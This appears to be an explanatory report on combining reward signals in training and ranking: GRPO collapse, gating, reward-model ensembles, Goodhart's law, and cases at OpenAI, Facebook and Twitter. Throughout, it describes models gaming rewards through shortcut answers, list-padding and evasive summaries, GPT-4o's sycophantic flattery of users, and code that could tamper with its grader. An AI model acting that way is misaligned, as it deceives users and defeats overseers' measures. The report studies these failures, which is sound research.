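In the negative-answer setting, weighting the auxiliary reward at 0.1 and correctness at 0.9 prevented collapse in the 4B model but not in the 1.7B model. Across runs of the smaller model with auxiliary weights from 0.1 to 0.5, lower weights delayed the collapse, but every run ended with nearly 100% negative answers.

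This happens because GRPO divides rewards by their spread within a group. Suppose none of eight answers is correct and one is negative, so the negative answer earns 0.1 and the others earn 0. Dividing by the standard deviation cancels the 0.1 weight, and the negative answer gets an advantage of 2.47. It would get the same advantage with a weight of 0.5 or 0.001. If one of the other answers is correct, the rewards are 0.9, 0.1 and six zeros. The correct answer's advantage is then 2.46 and the negative answer's is −0.08, so the weight works as the designer intended.

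A small weight therefore protects correctness only in groups that contain a correct answer. If the model solves a problem 5% of the time, two-thirds of groups of eight answers contain no correct one. If it solves the problem 50% of the time, fewer than one group in 200 lacks a correct answer. Trained on correctness alone, the 4B model reached an average accuracy of 50% and the 1.7B model reached 31%. Both had started below 10%, so the larger model probably avoided this problem by learning quickly enough that groups without a correct answer became rare. The same weight still failed with the brevity reward at both sizes.

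The two-strategy model gives similar results for incompatible rewards (η = 0). If ρ is at least 0.75, any auxiliary weight smaller than the primary weight is safe. If ρ is 0.3, the auxiliary weight must be below about a fifth of the primary weight. If the model also starts out favouring the auxiliary strategy, even a thousandth of the primary weight is too much. Real training mixes easy and hard problems, and the same network answers all of them, so a habit it picks up on the hard ones can spread to the easy ones.

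Leaving out the division by the standard deviation would preserve the designer's weights. In the two-strategy model, the primary strategy then wins if the auxiliary weight is less than ρ times the primary weight. Li and colleagues trained language models without the division only on equally weighted rewards, so they did not test a small auxiliary weight. Nearly all of those runs collapsed or lost accuracy.

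### Fast programs and other models

For programming, the primary reward was for passing every test and the auxiliary reward was for speed. One version of the speed reward was for running in less than 60 milliseconds, which some correct programs can do. The other was for running in less than 3 milliseconds, which no correct program in the experiment did. The table shows pass@4 on 185 test problems.

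| Training | Under 60 ms, 1.7B | Under 60 ms, 4B | Under 3 ms, 1.7B | Under 3 ms, 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.176 | 0.459 | 0.176 | 0.459 |
| Correctness only | 0.325 | 0.593 | 0.325 | 0.593 |
| Plain sum | 0.096 | 0.350 | 0.000 | 0.108 |
| MO-GRPO | 0.148 | 0.372 | 0.016 | 0.123 |
| Gating | 0.355 | 0.595 | 0.335 | 0.585 |

Here the plain sum and MO-GRPO left every model worse than before training. This is stronger evidence than the brevity result because it doesn't depend on a low starting score. Gating kept the benefit of correctness training. With it, the 4B model's programs ran in 434 milliseconds on average under the 60-millisecond reward, compared with 486 after training on correctness alone.

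The negative-answer reward also greatly worsened the performance of two Llama models that had been good at their problems. Llama-3.1-8B had a pass@4 of 0.873 before training, 0.075 after training on the sum and 0.936 with gating. The brevity reward did this model less harm. Trained on the sum with a limit of 128 tokens, it learned to reason within the limit and was right on 55–62% of attempts, close to the 63% it achieved with gating. Training on correctness alone reached 77%. Training on the plain sum of compatible rewards therefore does not always end in collapse.

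A collapse can also come late in training, so checks made only in the first half can miss it. A model with 30 billion parameters, trained on the sum of correctness and negative answers, was as accurate for most of its training as a model trained on correctness alone. Then its accuracy fell to 4%, compared with 71% for the other model.

### Paying the auxiliary reward only for correct answers

The remedy proposed by Li and colleagues, Trust-Anchored Gating, makes one reward the anchor and pays the others only when an answer has earned it. With correctness (R_P) as the anchor and one auxiliary reward (R_A), the combined reward is

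R = R_P (1 + λR_A) / (1 + λ),

where λ sets how much the auxiliary reward matters. With λ = 1, a wrong answer earns 0 whether or not it is short, a long correct answer earns 0.5, and a short correct answer earns 1. Unlike the minimum rule, gating pays for a correct answer that lacks the auxiliary property.

For η = 0.1 and ρ = 0.9, the auxiliary strategy now earns 0.10 on average and the primary strategy earns 0.505. By Theorem 2, GRPO moves towards choosing the primary strategy every time, from any starting point and for any positive λ, as long as ρ is above zero and η is below 1. An answer that earns only the auxiliary reward has the lowest possible score, so it can never have a positive advantage.

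The exact value of λ made little difference. As λ went from 0.25 to 4, the 1.7B model's accuracy with the brevity reward stayed between 25% and 28%. This is partly because λ affects an update only if the group contains all three scores. If the group contains only two, dividing by the standard deviation cancels λ, just as it cancels a small weight.

Gating shortened answers by 33% for the smaller Qwen model and 44% for the larger, compared with correctness training alone, and it lowered pass@4 by three to five percentage points. Although short wrong answers earned nothing under gating, they made up 39% of the smaller model's answers with λ = 1, up from at most 2% before training. Brevity seems to have spread from problems the model could solve to ones it could not.

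### Choosing which reward to trust

A designer who knows that correctness matters most can make it the anchor. For other cases, Li and colleagues propose choosing the anchor automatically. They train a separate copy of the model on each reward alone for 300 steps and measure how far each copy has moved from the original. The reward that moved its copy least becomes the anchor. They reason that a reward with a shortcut moves its copy further because it leads to behaviour the original model hardly ever showed, such as giving the same negative number every time.

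They measure the movement by the KL divergence per token, averaged over text that the trained copy writes. Averaging over the original model's text can hide large changes. If 5% of the copy's answers follow a strange new pattern, that average cannot exceed about 0.05, however strange the pattern is, because the original model almost never writes such answers. The average over the copy's own text grows as the pattern becomes less likely under the original model. For the 4B model, it was 4.18 for brevity and 1.01 for correctness, so correctness became the anchor. Averaging over the original model's text gave 0.15 for brevity and 0.68 for correctness, which would have made brevity the anchor. Measured on the copy's text, the auxiliary reward moved the Qwen models between 2.8 and 23 times as far as correctness did, and the procedure chose correctness every time.

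Before training, the models rarely did what the mathematics rewards measured. By contrast, 64% of the untrained 1.7B model's programs and 30% of the 4B model's already met the programming reward's 3-millisecond limit, yet the procedure still chose correctness. But training on something a model already does almost every time would hardly change the model. If nearly all of an assistant's answers were already polite, for example, the procedure could choose politeness over correctness. Gating would then reward correctness only in polite answers and give some reward to a polite wrong answer. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a small change in the model does not guarantee agreement with the true reward. The method also assumes that at least one of the rewards has no such shortcut.

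### Weights against conditions

Earlier in 2026, Liu and colleagues had compared smaller weights on the length reward with a conditioned reward, which gives the length reward only if the answer is correct. They trained DeepSeek-R1-7B with both GRPO and GDPO, using the 4,000-token limit from their mathematics experiments and keeping the weight on correctness at 1. The table gives averages over five sets of problems. Before training, accuracy was 68.0%, and 54.2% of answers exceeded the limit.

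| Method and length weight | Accuracy, ordinary reward | Too long | Accuracy, conditioned reward | Too long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, 1 | 68.3% | 0.9% | 68.3% | 10.7% |
| GRPO, 0.25 | 68.8% | 2.1% | 70.6% | 20.2% |
| GDPO, 1 | 68.8% | 0.2% | 70.4% | 4.9% |
| GDPO, 0.25 | 69.3% | 1.6% | 71.2% | 13.8% |

With the ordinary reward, cutting the length weight to a quarter barely changed the models' behaviour. Weights of 0.5 and 0.75 had even less effect, and the models sometimes gave fewer overlong answers at 0.5 than at 0.75. With the conditioned reward, lower weights led to more overlong answers, as a designer would expect.

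When correctness is either 0 or 1, a length reward conditioned on correctness, with weight w, gives a total of R_P + wR_P R_A = R_P(1 + wR_A). Apart from a constant factor, which does not affect GRPO, this is the formula for gating with λ = w. The two groups therefore tested the same reward with GRPO in different settings. With a limit of 200 tokens, the reward prevented collapse in models that collapsed without it. With 4,000 tokens, there was no collapse to prevent, presumably because a correct solution usually fits within the limit, and conditioning the length reward at full weight did not improve GRPO's average accuracy.

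The condition helped more on the hard AIME problems. At full weight, it raised accuracy from 50.2% to 53.3% with GRPO and from 53.1% to 57.7% with GDPO. Part of this gain may come from a looser limit on length, since the share of overlong answers also rose, from 2.1% to 29.2% with GRPO and from 0.2% to 12.3% with GDPO. Liu and colleagues say that conditioning completely stops the easier reward from dominating, but their training curves still show a slight early drop in correctness.

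### Partly correct answers and groups with no wrong ones

A gate is simple when an answer is either right or wrong. *What Broke & Why* describes a search agent whose correctness score, F1, runs from 0 to 1 according to how well its answer matches a reference. Its reward, which the notes report as a successful repair after a plain sum had failed, is

R = F1 + F1 × sigmoid(F1) × (auxiliary rewards).

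The sigmoid function rises smoothly from 0.50 at F1 = 0 to 0.73 at F1 = 1. A completely wrong answer earns nothing, but the notes' claim that the auxiliary rewards cannot improve at the expense of correctness is too strong. If the auxiliary rewards can add up to 1, an answer with an F1 of 0.6 and full auxiliary rewards earns 0.99, while an answer with an F1 of 0.8 and no auxiliary rewards earns 0.80.

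Even with a right-or-wrong score, a gate has no effect once every answer in a group is correct. *CONCUR* (Leng, Si and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with GDPO. If all eight answers are correct and one scores 0.01 less for length than the others, normalisation gives that answer a score of −2.47. In a group of four correct answers with full length scores and four wrong ones, each wrong answer scores −1.87. GDPO can thus penalise a trivial difference in length more than a mistake.

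Researchers measured the effect by training language models on mathematics, programming, instruction following and writing together. The models also received gated rewards for length and, in writing, for a reward model's score. For Qwen3-4B-Base, removing all the gated rewards raised the mathematics score by 7.9 points and lowered the writing score by 5.3. Two other models showed the same pattern. Gating alone had not stopped these rewards from hurting performance in mathematics.

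CONCUR instead changes the auxiliary scores within each group only as much as needed to ensure that an answer with a higher primary score never gets a lower auxiliary score, and that all answers with a perfect primary score get the same auxiliary score. On Qwen3-4B-Base, the standard version scored 48.8 in mathematics and 68.6 in writing, compared with 41.3 and 62.3 for GDPO with ordinary gating. The language model that judged the writing had also supplied rewards in training, and the gains were smaller with a second judge.

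However, when correctness is all or nothing, CONCUR no longer rewards a short correct answer more than a long one, and the models' length scores on correct mathematics answers fell. Li and colleagues designed their gate to provide that extra reward. A developer who mainly wants accuracy has reason to remove the gate, but one who must also keep answers short needs some version of it.

Both methods also assume the designer can name one primary reward for each task. Li and colleagues leave open how to handle several main objectives, such as the accuracy and safety of medical advice. For the painkiller question, a gate with correctness as the anchor would give the highest reward to a short answer with the right dose, so training could still remove the warning about alcohol. Gating also increases the reward for gaming the primary measure, because a wrong answer that passes the correctness check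 earns the auxiliary reward as well.

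## Has this happened in systems that people use?

The collapses described so far happened in models that researchers trained to study the problem. Companies also train chatbots and rank posts on several measures at once, and some of their products have gone wrong in similar ways. The causes are harder to establish for these products, because the public usually has to rely on the company's account, leaked documents or outside audits, while a researcher can repeat a training run with one reward removed.

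### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, which then had some 500 million weekly users. The updated model was sycophantic, meaning that it tried to please users at the expense of honesty. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. On Sunday 27 April, the company changed the model's standing instructions in response, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

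OpenAI trains its chat models by reinforcement learning on a weighted set of reward signals. When choosing the signals, it considers whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether users like them, and whether they follow the Model Spec, its published description of how its models should behave. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also changed how the model used memories of past conversations and brought in fresher data.

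Each change had looked beneficial individually. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they may have increased sycophancy, because they weakened the influence of its primary reward signal, which "had been holding sycophancy in check". The company doesn't say what that signal measures.

A signal can lose influence even if its own weight stays the same. Suppose the primary signal scores a flattering answer 0.3 below an honest one, and two changes to training each favour the flattering answer by 0.2. The honest answer still leads by 0.1 after either change alone, so testing the changes separately would not reveal that the flattering answer leads by 0.1 when both are made.

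If this assessment is right, the failure combined gaming and neglect, because agreeable answers got better user feedback but had less of what the primary signal rewarded.

Before release, OpenAI's offline evaluations of the update, which cover areas such as mathematics, coding and personality, generally looked good. So did an A/B test in which a small number of users tried the new model. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but none of the evaluations used to approve a release measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the update on the basis of the good test results and later called this the wrong decision.

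The A/B test was a poor check for flattery. Its metrics included thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, preferences between pairs of answers, and usage patterns. People who give flattering answers a thumbs-up when their feedback is used for training will probably do the same in a trial. The test and the new reward therefore shared an error, so agreement between them was weak evidence that the answers were good.

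It is fairly certain that the update caused the sycophancy, since OpenAI describes the restored version as more balanced. It is much less certain which part was responsible, because the rollback reversed all the changes together. The post-mortem gives no weights and no comparison with a model trained without the new signal. OpenAI also reports that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect. A few days earlier, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* had given a simpler explanation, that the company "focused too much on short-term feedback". The two explanations are compatible, but both come from OpenAI.

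OpenAI promised to change both its rewards and its release process. It would weight long-term user satisfaction heavily, which should catch flattery that people enjoy at first and later resent. But long-term satisfaction is still a proxy, and a user may stay happy for months with an assistant that endorses bad decisions.

OpenAI also planned changes to its release process that don't depend on finding a better reward. It said it would add tests for sycophancy and treat problems with personality, deception and reliability as reasons to block a release, even when A/B tests look good. It also planned to give more weight to experts' impressions and to offer an optional early trial to users who wanted to give direct feedback. Under such a rule, the testers' doubts in April could have stopped the release despite the larger number of favourable metrics. How well this works depends on whether managers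 accept a vague objection when the metrics are favourable.

### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

Social-media companies have optimised weighted sums for much longer. Facebook (2021) explains that its models predict how likely a user is to like a post, share it or take other actions on it. These predictions can rank posts differently, since a user may be more likely to like a friend's running video but more likely to share an article. Facebook therefore orders each user's feed by a weighted sum of the predictions.

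In January 2018 Facebook changed its News Feed ranking to favour posts that start conversations and meaningful interactions, a change announced in *Bringing People Closer Together* (Mosseri, 2018). Chief executive Mark Zuckerberg said that this would improve people's well-being and that he expected them to spend less time on the site. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021), a Wall Street Journal investigation based on internal documents, found that Facebook also made the change because comments, likes and reshares had declined during 2017 and it feared that users would eventually leave.

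The new metric, "meaningful social interactions" or MSI, gave one point for a like, five for a reaction such as "love" or "angry" or a reshare without text, and 30 for a significant comment or reshare. Multipliers adjusted the points according to how close the two people were. Before multipliers, a post with 100 likes earned 100 points, while one with ten likes and four significant comments earned 130, even if the commenters were insulting each other.

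Facebook drew on surveys of more than 69,000 people in five countries to set the weights, according to a CNN story carried by the television station KEYT. The surveys asked which feedback people found meaningful to give and receive. But they showed what interactions meant to people before anyone had a reason to provoke those interactions. They also suggested that who people interacted with mattered more than whether they commented or shared.

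The results matched that finding. Internal research reported by Hagey and Horwitz found that people considered posts from close connections more meaningful than those from distant acquaintances, and that such posts were more trustworthy. The extra weight on comments and reshares caused the harm. Facebook's researchers found that misinformation, toxicity and violence were "inordinately prevalent" among reshares. In repeated surveys during the summer of 2018, many users said their feeds had got worse.

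The change succeeded on its own terms. Tests in August 2018 showed that it had slowed the decline in comments and mostly improved the number of people using Facebook each day. MSI left out truthfulness and civility, so this was partly a case of omission. It was also a case of gaming, because MSI was supposed to reward meaningful conversation but gave the same points to a quarrel.

Publishers and politicians adapted too. Jonah Peretti, the head of BuzzFeed, an online publisher, complained to Facebook that his staff felt pressure to "make bad content or underperform". In Poland, one party's social-media team estimated that the change had shifted its posts from an even mix of positive and negative to 80% negative. Both accounts come from interested parties, since BuzzFeed's traffic had fallen by 13% in the first half of 2018 and a political party may prefer to blame an algorithm for its own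 tone. Facebook's spokesman replied that partisan divisions had been growing for decades before social media existed.

The best causal evidence comes from Facebook's own tests of a component called downstream MSI, which promoted a post if people were likely to comment on it or share it further along a chain of reshares. Reducing this component for civic and health topics reduced the spread of false content, and Facebook made this change in spring 2020. When staff proposed extending it, Facebook judged the proposal by the same faulty measure. Zuckerberg said he wouldn't launch it if there was "a material tradeoff with MSI impact".

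### What happened when Facebook changed the weights

In the Washington Post article *Five points for anger, one for a ‘like’*, Merrill and Oremus (2021) reconstructed the history of the reactions from internal documents. The table shows how many likes each reaction was worth.

| Period | Angry | Love and sad |
|---|---|---|
| From 2017 | 5 | 5 |
| From 2018 | 4 | 4 |
| 2020, before September | 1.5 | 1.5 |
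| From September 2020 | 0 | 2 |

Facebook reasoned that a reaction signals a stronger response than a like because it takes an extra step. The company also tended to give high weights to new features it wanted people to adopt, a reason unrelated to how much users value a post. Live video could get up to 600 times the usual weight, which, according to one internal document, caused several low-quality videos to spread rapidly.

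In 2019 the company's data scientists confirmed that angry reactions were much more frequent on misinformation, toxic posts and low-quality news. Staff proposed giving the reactions different weights, but managers dropped the plan at the last minute. One employee later wrote that "the voice of caution won out by not trying to distinguish different reaction types". The equal weights stayed in place and continued to promote posts that made people angry.

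After Facebook set the weight on angry reactions to zero, its data scientists found that users saw less misinformation, disturbing content and graphic violence, but were as active on the site as before. If that is right, the weight had been doing harm without increasing engagement, which was its purpose.

The angry reaction's share of the harm is open to dispute. Reason (2021) objects that "love" carried the same weight and that people used it far more often, with 11 billion clicks a week against 429 million for "angry". At five points each, angry reactions would have supplied only about 2% of all the points from likes, loves and angry reactions. But ranking depends on the differences between posts, and angry reactions were concentrated on particular kinds of post, so they could still decide which news story appeared first despite their small share of the total.

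A better reason for caution is that Facebook changed other signals at the same time. For example, it stopped counting single-character comments. Until then, a comment of one full stop had been worth 15 likes, and people had used such comments to push posts up the feed. Unless the data scientists tested each change separately, some of the improvement may have come from no longer counting these comments.

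Facebook's attempts to correct the weighted sum also failed for some posts. The company could halve the score of a post that its software judged harmful, and for an average post, with a score of a few hundred, this was usually enough to push it far down the feed. But scores had no upper limit, and a few reached a billion, so a post could lose half its score and still appear at the top. A penalty that multiplies the score by a fraction is least effective on the posts that the other signals have promoted most.

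### Twitter's ranking and what users say they want

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) reports an audit of Twitter by outside researchers, unlike Facebook's documents, which describe the company's investigation of itself. Twitter's ranking combined predictions of ten kinds of engagement, including replies, retweets and lingering on a tweet for at least two minutes. The researchers registered their hypotheses and analysis plan in advance.

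In February 2023, the researchers recruited 806 American Twitter users. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown each person, while hiding them from view. They also collected the ten most recent tweets from the accounts the person followed. Participants then saw both sets in random order and answered questions about each tweet, including whether they wanted to see tweets like it. The table shows how the algorithm's selection differed from the chronological one, in standard deviations.

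| Outcome | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 |
| Partisanship of political tweets | +0.24 |
| Hostility towards the other political side | +0.24 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 |
| Happiness felt by the reader | +0.12 |
| Reader's opinion of the other political side | −0.17 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, all topics | +0.06 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, politics only | −0.18 |

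Twitter's internal experiments had shown that people spent more time on the site with the algorithm than with the chronological feed. In the audit, users' stated preference was only slightly higher for the algorithm's tweets than for those in the chronological feed, and for political tweets it was lower. An average over all tweets would hide that loss, but the audit doesn't show that engagement ranking made the feed worse for users as a whole.

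Milli and colleagues then simulated feeds ranked by what people said they wanted to see. They scored the roughly 20 tweets each person had rated as 1 for "yes", 0 for "indifferent" and −1 for "no", and kept the top ten. The resulting feeds were less angry and less partisan than the algorithm's. However, almost all of the drop in partisanship came from removing tweets by the other political side. Hostility towards the reader's own side fell, but hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. What people say they want is also a proxy, and ranking by it can favour hearing only from one's own side.

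When the researchers broke ties in favour of tweets without such hostility, instead of at random, the feeds contained much less of it and no more content from the reader's own side than before. This worked partly because a three-point scale produces many ties, so the researchers could use a second objective to break them without compromising the first.

Because each person rated tweets from both feeds, the audit is good evidence that the ranking changed what people would see. It doesn't show which of the ten signals was responsible or whether different weights would have avoided the problem. The participants were also younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in a national survey. On lasting effects, Milli and colleagues cite experiments on Facebook and Instagram in which changing the ranking had no significant effect on users' hostility to the other party. Those experiments could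 not measure the effect of writers changing their posts to suit the ranking, as the European parties said they had.

### Choosing weights when some signals are easy to manipulate

If comments are easier to provoke than likes, whether they should count for less depends on whose interests the weights serve, according to a mathematical model in *Choosing the Right Weights* (Milli, Pierson and Garg, 2023).

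Two producers compete for the attention of one user, who values one producer's item more than the other's. For each kind of behaviour j, such as a like or a comment, the platform predicts the user's response to an item as

yⱼ = v + bⱼ + noise + eⱼ.

Here v is the item's true value to the user, bⱼ is the user's bias towards responding to it in that way, and eⱼ is the producer's effort to provoke the response. The platform ranks items by the weighted sum of these predictions. A behaviour's faithfulness, Fⱼ, is the average gap between its predictions for the better and worse items, before any manipulation. Its noise has variance σⱼ².

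The chance that the better item comes first depends on the ratio of the average score gap to the noise. It is highest when each measure's weight is proportional to its faithfulness divided by its variance, Fⱼ/σⱼ². Suppose survey answers have a faithfulness of 0.8 and a variance of 0.8, because few people answer surveys and predictions from them are poor. Likes have a faithfulness of 0.3 and a variance of 0.1. The ratios are 1 and 3, so likes should get three times the weight of surveys, even though likes are less faithful. The better item then comes first 82% of the time, compared with 76% when weights are proportional to faithfulness alone and 74% when only surveys are used.

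Ease of manipulation doesn't appear in the formula because the two producers' efforts cancel. Manipulation is equally hard for both and they compete for the same prize, so in equilibrium they put in the same effort, and the user sees the items in the same order as if neither had manipulated anything. The producers still lose, because each spends effort just to keep up with the other. Weights chosen to benefit the producers should therefore favour signals that are hard to manipulate.

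The result assumes that producers are equally good at manipulation and that manipulation doesn't change an item's value. Facebook's experience calls both assumptions into question. A page owner who knows that a one-character comment is worth 15 likes has an advantage over one who doesn't. If a party makes its posts nastier to attract comments, its rivals may do the same, and the ranking may not change, but users still see nastier posts. When these assumptions fail, how easily a signal can be manipulated also matters to users.

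The researchers tested their weights on a dataset of about 70 million web links shared on Facebook. They estimated weights from each month of 2017 and used them to rank the next month's most viewed links. Their weights produced more user value than Facebook's own weights, which counted every emoji reaction as five likes, and more than weights based on faithfulness alone. The top links contained less misinformation and came from better sources, although the researchers had not optimised for either.

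However, the measure of value in this test was an assumption. The researchers treated a "love" reaction as one unit of value and gave every other reaction a value equal to its correlation with "love". As a result, they gave the most weight to "love" and "wow". Merrill and Oremus report that Facebook's data scientists had found "wow" to be more common on toxic posts and misinformation. The simulated ranking still reduced misinformation, but publishers in 2017 were not competing for "wow" reactions at that weight, and they would have had a reason to do so if Facebook had adopted it.

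## Are many measures harder to game than one?

Facebook ranked posts by many signals at once, and people still pushed posts up the feed by leaving comments that contained only a full stop. Even so, using more measures is common advice for dealing with Goodhart's law. Thomas and Uminsky (2020), in *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI*, recommend a "slate" of metrics, partly to give a fuller picture and partly to reduce gaming. They support the claim about gaming with a 2009 Harvard Business Review article by Likierman, which argues that "it's a lot harder to game several of them at once".

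One of Likierman's two examples is Clifford Chance, an international law firm that stopped basing bonuses on billable hours alone and adopted seven criteria, including quality of work, integrity and contribution to the community. The other is SoftBank, a Japanese telecommunications company that measured performance over three time horizons. Thomas and Uminsky give no figures on whether gaming then fell at either company.

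Another difference is that SoftBank took several measures of roughly the same thing, while Clifford Chance added measures of different things. Comparing the measures with one another can reveal errors only in SoftBank's case. If three tests of correctness disagree about an answer, at least one test is wrong, but an answer can score high for correctness and low for brevity without either score being wrong.

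### How much redundancy helps

Suppose several proxies measure the same value. Each equals the true value plus an error that all the proxies share, such as a liking for a confident tone, plus an error of its own. Let the true value have a variance of 1, the shared error 0.5 and each proxy's own error 1, and let all of them be normally distributed and independent. Averaging n proxies divides the variance of their own errors by n but leaves the shared error as it was. Each point of average score therefore predicts

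1 / (1 + 0.5 + 1/n)

points of true value. This is 0.40 with one proxy and 0.57 with four, and it never exceeds 0.67 however many the designer adds. The rest of a high score is error, and more and more of that error is the shared kind. With one proxy, each point of score contains on average 0.20 points of shared error and 0.40 of the proxy's own error. With a very large number of proxies, it contains 0.33 points of shared error and almost nothing else.

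The designer can't detect the shared error by comparing the proxies with each other. Any two have a correlation of 0.6, but this figure doesn't show how much of the agreement comes from the true value and how much from the error.

Suppose instead that each proxy measures a different value, with the same errors as before, and the true objective is the average of these values. If the values are independent, they partly cancel in the average, as the proxies' own errors do, but the shared error does not. Each point of average score then predicts only 1/(2 + 0.5n) points of the true objective.

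| Number of proxies | All measure the same value | Each measures a different value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 4 | 0.57 | 0.25 |
| 16 | 0.64 | 0.10 |
| No limit | 0.67 | 0 |

It is still better to measure more of the values that matter, because fewer are left out. If four values matter, each point of score predicts 0.10 points of the true objective when the designer measures only one of them, and 0.25 when the designer measures all four. But adding measures doesn't make the total harder to game, and an error that affects every score does more damage as the number of measures grows.

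Thomas and Uminsky also advise against combining a slate of metrics into one score. A manager can read seven separate figures and notice when they diverge, but standard training methods require a single score. Their other two recommendations are to combine metrics with qualitative accounts and to involve the people a system affects. These may do more to reduce shared error, since conversations with users are unlikely to mislead in the same way as automated scores.

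### One measure with very large errors

In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) model a single measure as the goal plus an independent error, with a designer who keeps only the highest-scoring options. They prove that the effect of stricter selection on expected true value depends on the tail of the error, meaning how quickly large errors become rare. With normal errors, stricter selection always raises the expected true value, but by smaller and smaller amounts.

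| Goal | Error | What happens to the goal as selection gets stricter |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Normal | Keeps rising, while its correlation with the measure fades very slowly |
| Between 0 and 1 | Exponential | Rises, then levels off |
| Between 0 and 1 | Power law | Rises, then falls back towards its average |

Under a power law, the chance of an error larger than x is proportional to a negative power of x, such as 1/x³. With 1/x³, errors ten times as large are a thousand times as rare, whereas under a normal distribution they would be practically impossible. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call the levelling-off a weak form of Goodhart's law and the fall a strong one.

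The fall comes from a property of power laws. When an error with a 1/x³ tail exceeds some level, it does so by half that level on average. Suppose an option needs a score of 100 to be selected. An option with a goal of 0 needs an error of at least 100, and if selected it scores 150 on average. An option with a goal of 1 needs an error of at least 99, and if selected it scores 149.5 on average. Among the selected options, a higher score is therefore a sign of a slightly worse option.

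Errors that are independent of the goal can erase the gain from selection, but they can't make the selected options worse than average, because an option with a higher true value always needs less luck to pass the threshold. Errors that depend on the goal can do more harm. El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that if the error's tail is heaviest for the worst options, true value can fall without limit, even if the error averages zero and has the same variance for every option. A grading program might have errors like this if it slightly misjudged ordinary code but wildly misjudged code that tampered with it.

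Their theorems concern one measure, but the effect on an average of several can be calculated. Suppose ten proxies measure the same normally distributed value, which has a variance of 1. Nine have independent normal errors, also with a variance of 1. The tenth has an error that exceeds x with probability 1/x³, for any x ≥ 1. The table shows how much each source adds to the average score in the most extreme cases.

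| One answer in | True value adds more than | The nine normal errors together add more than | The heavy-tailed error adds more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3.1 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| 100,000 | 4.3 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
| 10 million | 5.2 | 1.6 | 21.5 |

The best-scoring of 1,000 answers probably won because it was good, but the best-scoring of ten million almost certainly won because of the tenth proxy's heavy-tailed error. Averaging the ten proxies helped, since the tenth alone would have been misleading even among 1,000 answers. However, averaging only divides that error by ten, and choosing from more answers soon offsets the reduction.

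Ordinary testing could easily miss this because the tenth proxy's error has a variance of 0.75, which makes it the most precise of the ten by the usual standard. In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue that nobody can locate in advance the point at which optimisation becomes harmful, and that developers of general-purpose AI therefore need to limit how far they optimise. The example supports the claim that this point can't be located in advance. Whether developers need a limit also depends on how heavy the tails are in real systems, which the theorems do not establish.

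A check that scores each answer 0 or 1 can't produce such errors, because it can be wrong by at most one point, whereas Facebook's scores had no limit. The designer can also use the median of the ten proxies, which a single extreme score barely changes, but this works only if all ten measure the same value. If they measured ten different values, four of those values could fall to their minimum without changing the median.

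### Ensembles of reward models

Researchers have tried redundancy directly by training several reward models to predict the same human preferences, a set-up known as an ensemble. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five reward models on the same data with different random seeds and compared three ways of combining their scores. The first takes the mean. The second, worst-case optimisation, takes the lowest score. The third, uncertainty-weighted optimisation, subtracts a penalty for disagreement:

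mean of the scores − λ × variance of the scores.

The table applies the three rules to invented scores, with λ = 0.5, the setting that worked best in one of their experiments.

| Scores from the five models | Mean | Lowest | Uncertainty-weighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 2, 2, 2, 7 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 2.5 from all five | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 6 from all five | 6 | 6 | 6 |

The mean ranks the first answer above the second because one model gave it a very high score, and the other two rules reverse that order. None of the three rules shows whether the third answer is excellent or all five models have overrated it.

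Coste and colleagues used a larger reward model as the true objective and to label the training data. In some runs they reversed a quarter of the labels at random to imitate disagreement between human raters. They then generated up to 12,500 answers to each question and kept the one with the highest score. With noisy labels, the mean score eventually selected worse answers, while the two cautious rules did not. Compared with single reward models, ensembles improved the final result by about 30% with clean labels and up to 75% with noisy ones. In reinforcement learning, the cautious rules reduced the problem but eliminated it only with a small added penalty for moving away from the starting model. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably reduced performance.

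Random mistakes in the labels favour an ensemble because, unlike a human preference for long answers, they don't push all its members towards the same habit. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, used preferences from real people and reached a less optimistic conclusion. They also varied how much the members had in common. They started with five language models pretrained separately on general text and trained each one five times to predict preferences, which gave 25 reward models per task and size.

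All 25 reward models were about equally accurate on answers like those in the training data, but they disagreed about the answers that optimisation selected. Two reward models with different pretraining picked different answers as the best of 16 more than half the time. Ensembles did best when their members were pretrained separately. On a summarisation task, summaries chosen by a single large reward model beat those of the starting model 85.3% of the time. An ensemble whose members shared their pretraining reached 87.3%, and one with separately pretrained members reached 90%. Separately pretrained members seem to have shared fewer errors, and averaging can reduce the errors that members don't share.

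The ensemble did not prevent hacks that exploited what all its models had learned from the same preferences. Eisenstein and colleagues describe five hacks that appeared both with individual models and with the ensemble. About 8% of answers in the preference data for a helpful assistant were lists, but after training with the ensemble, about 50% of the assistant's answers were. Summaries doubled in length and copied more from the original text. When the reward was for factual accuracy, summaries became shorter and left out numbers, since a summary that makes few claims contains few errors. Taking the lowest score in the ensemble did not solve the problem and generally worked less well than the other rules for combining scores.

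Shared error affected the evaluation too. A larger reward model trained on the same preferences, used as an evaluator, detected less hacking in reinforcement learning than a general language model that had never seen those preferences.

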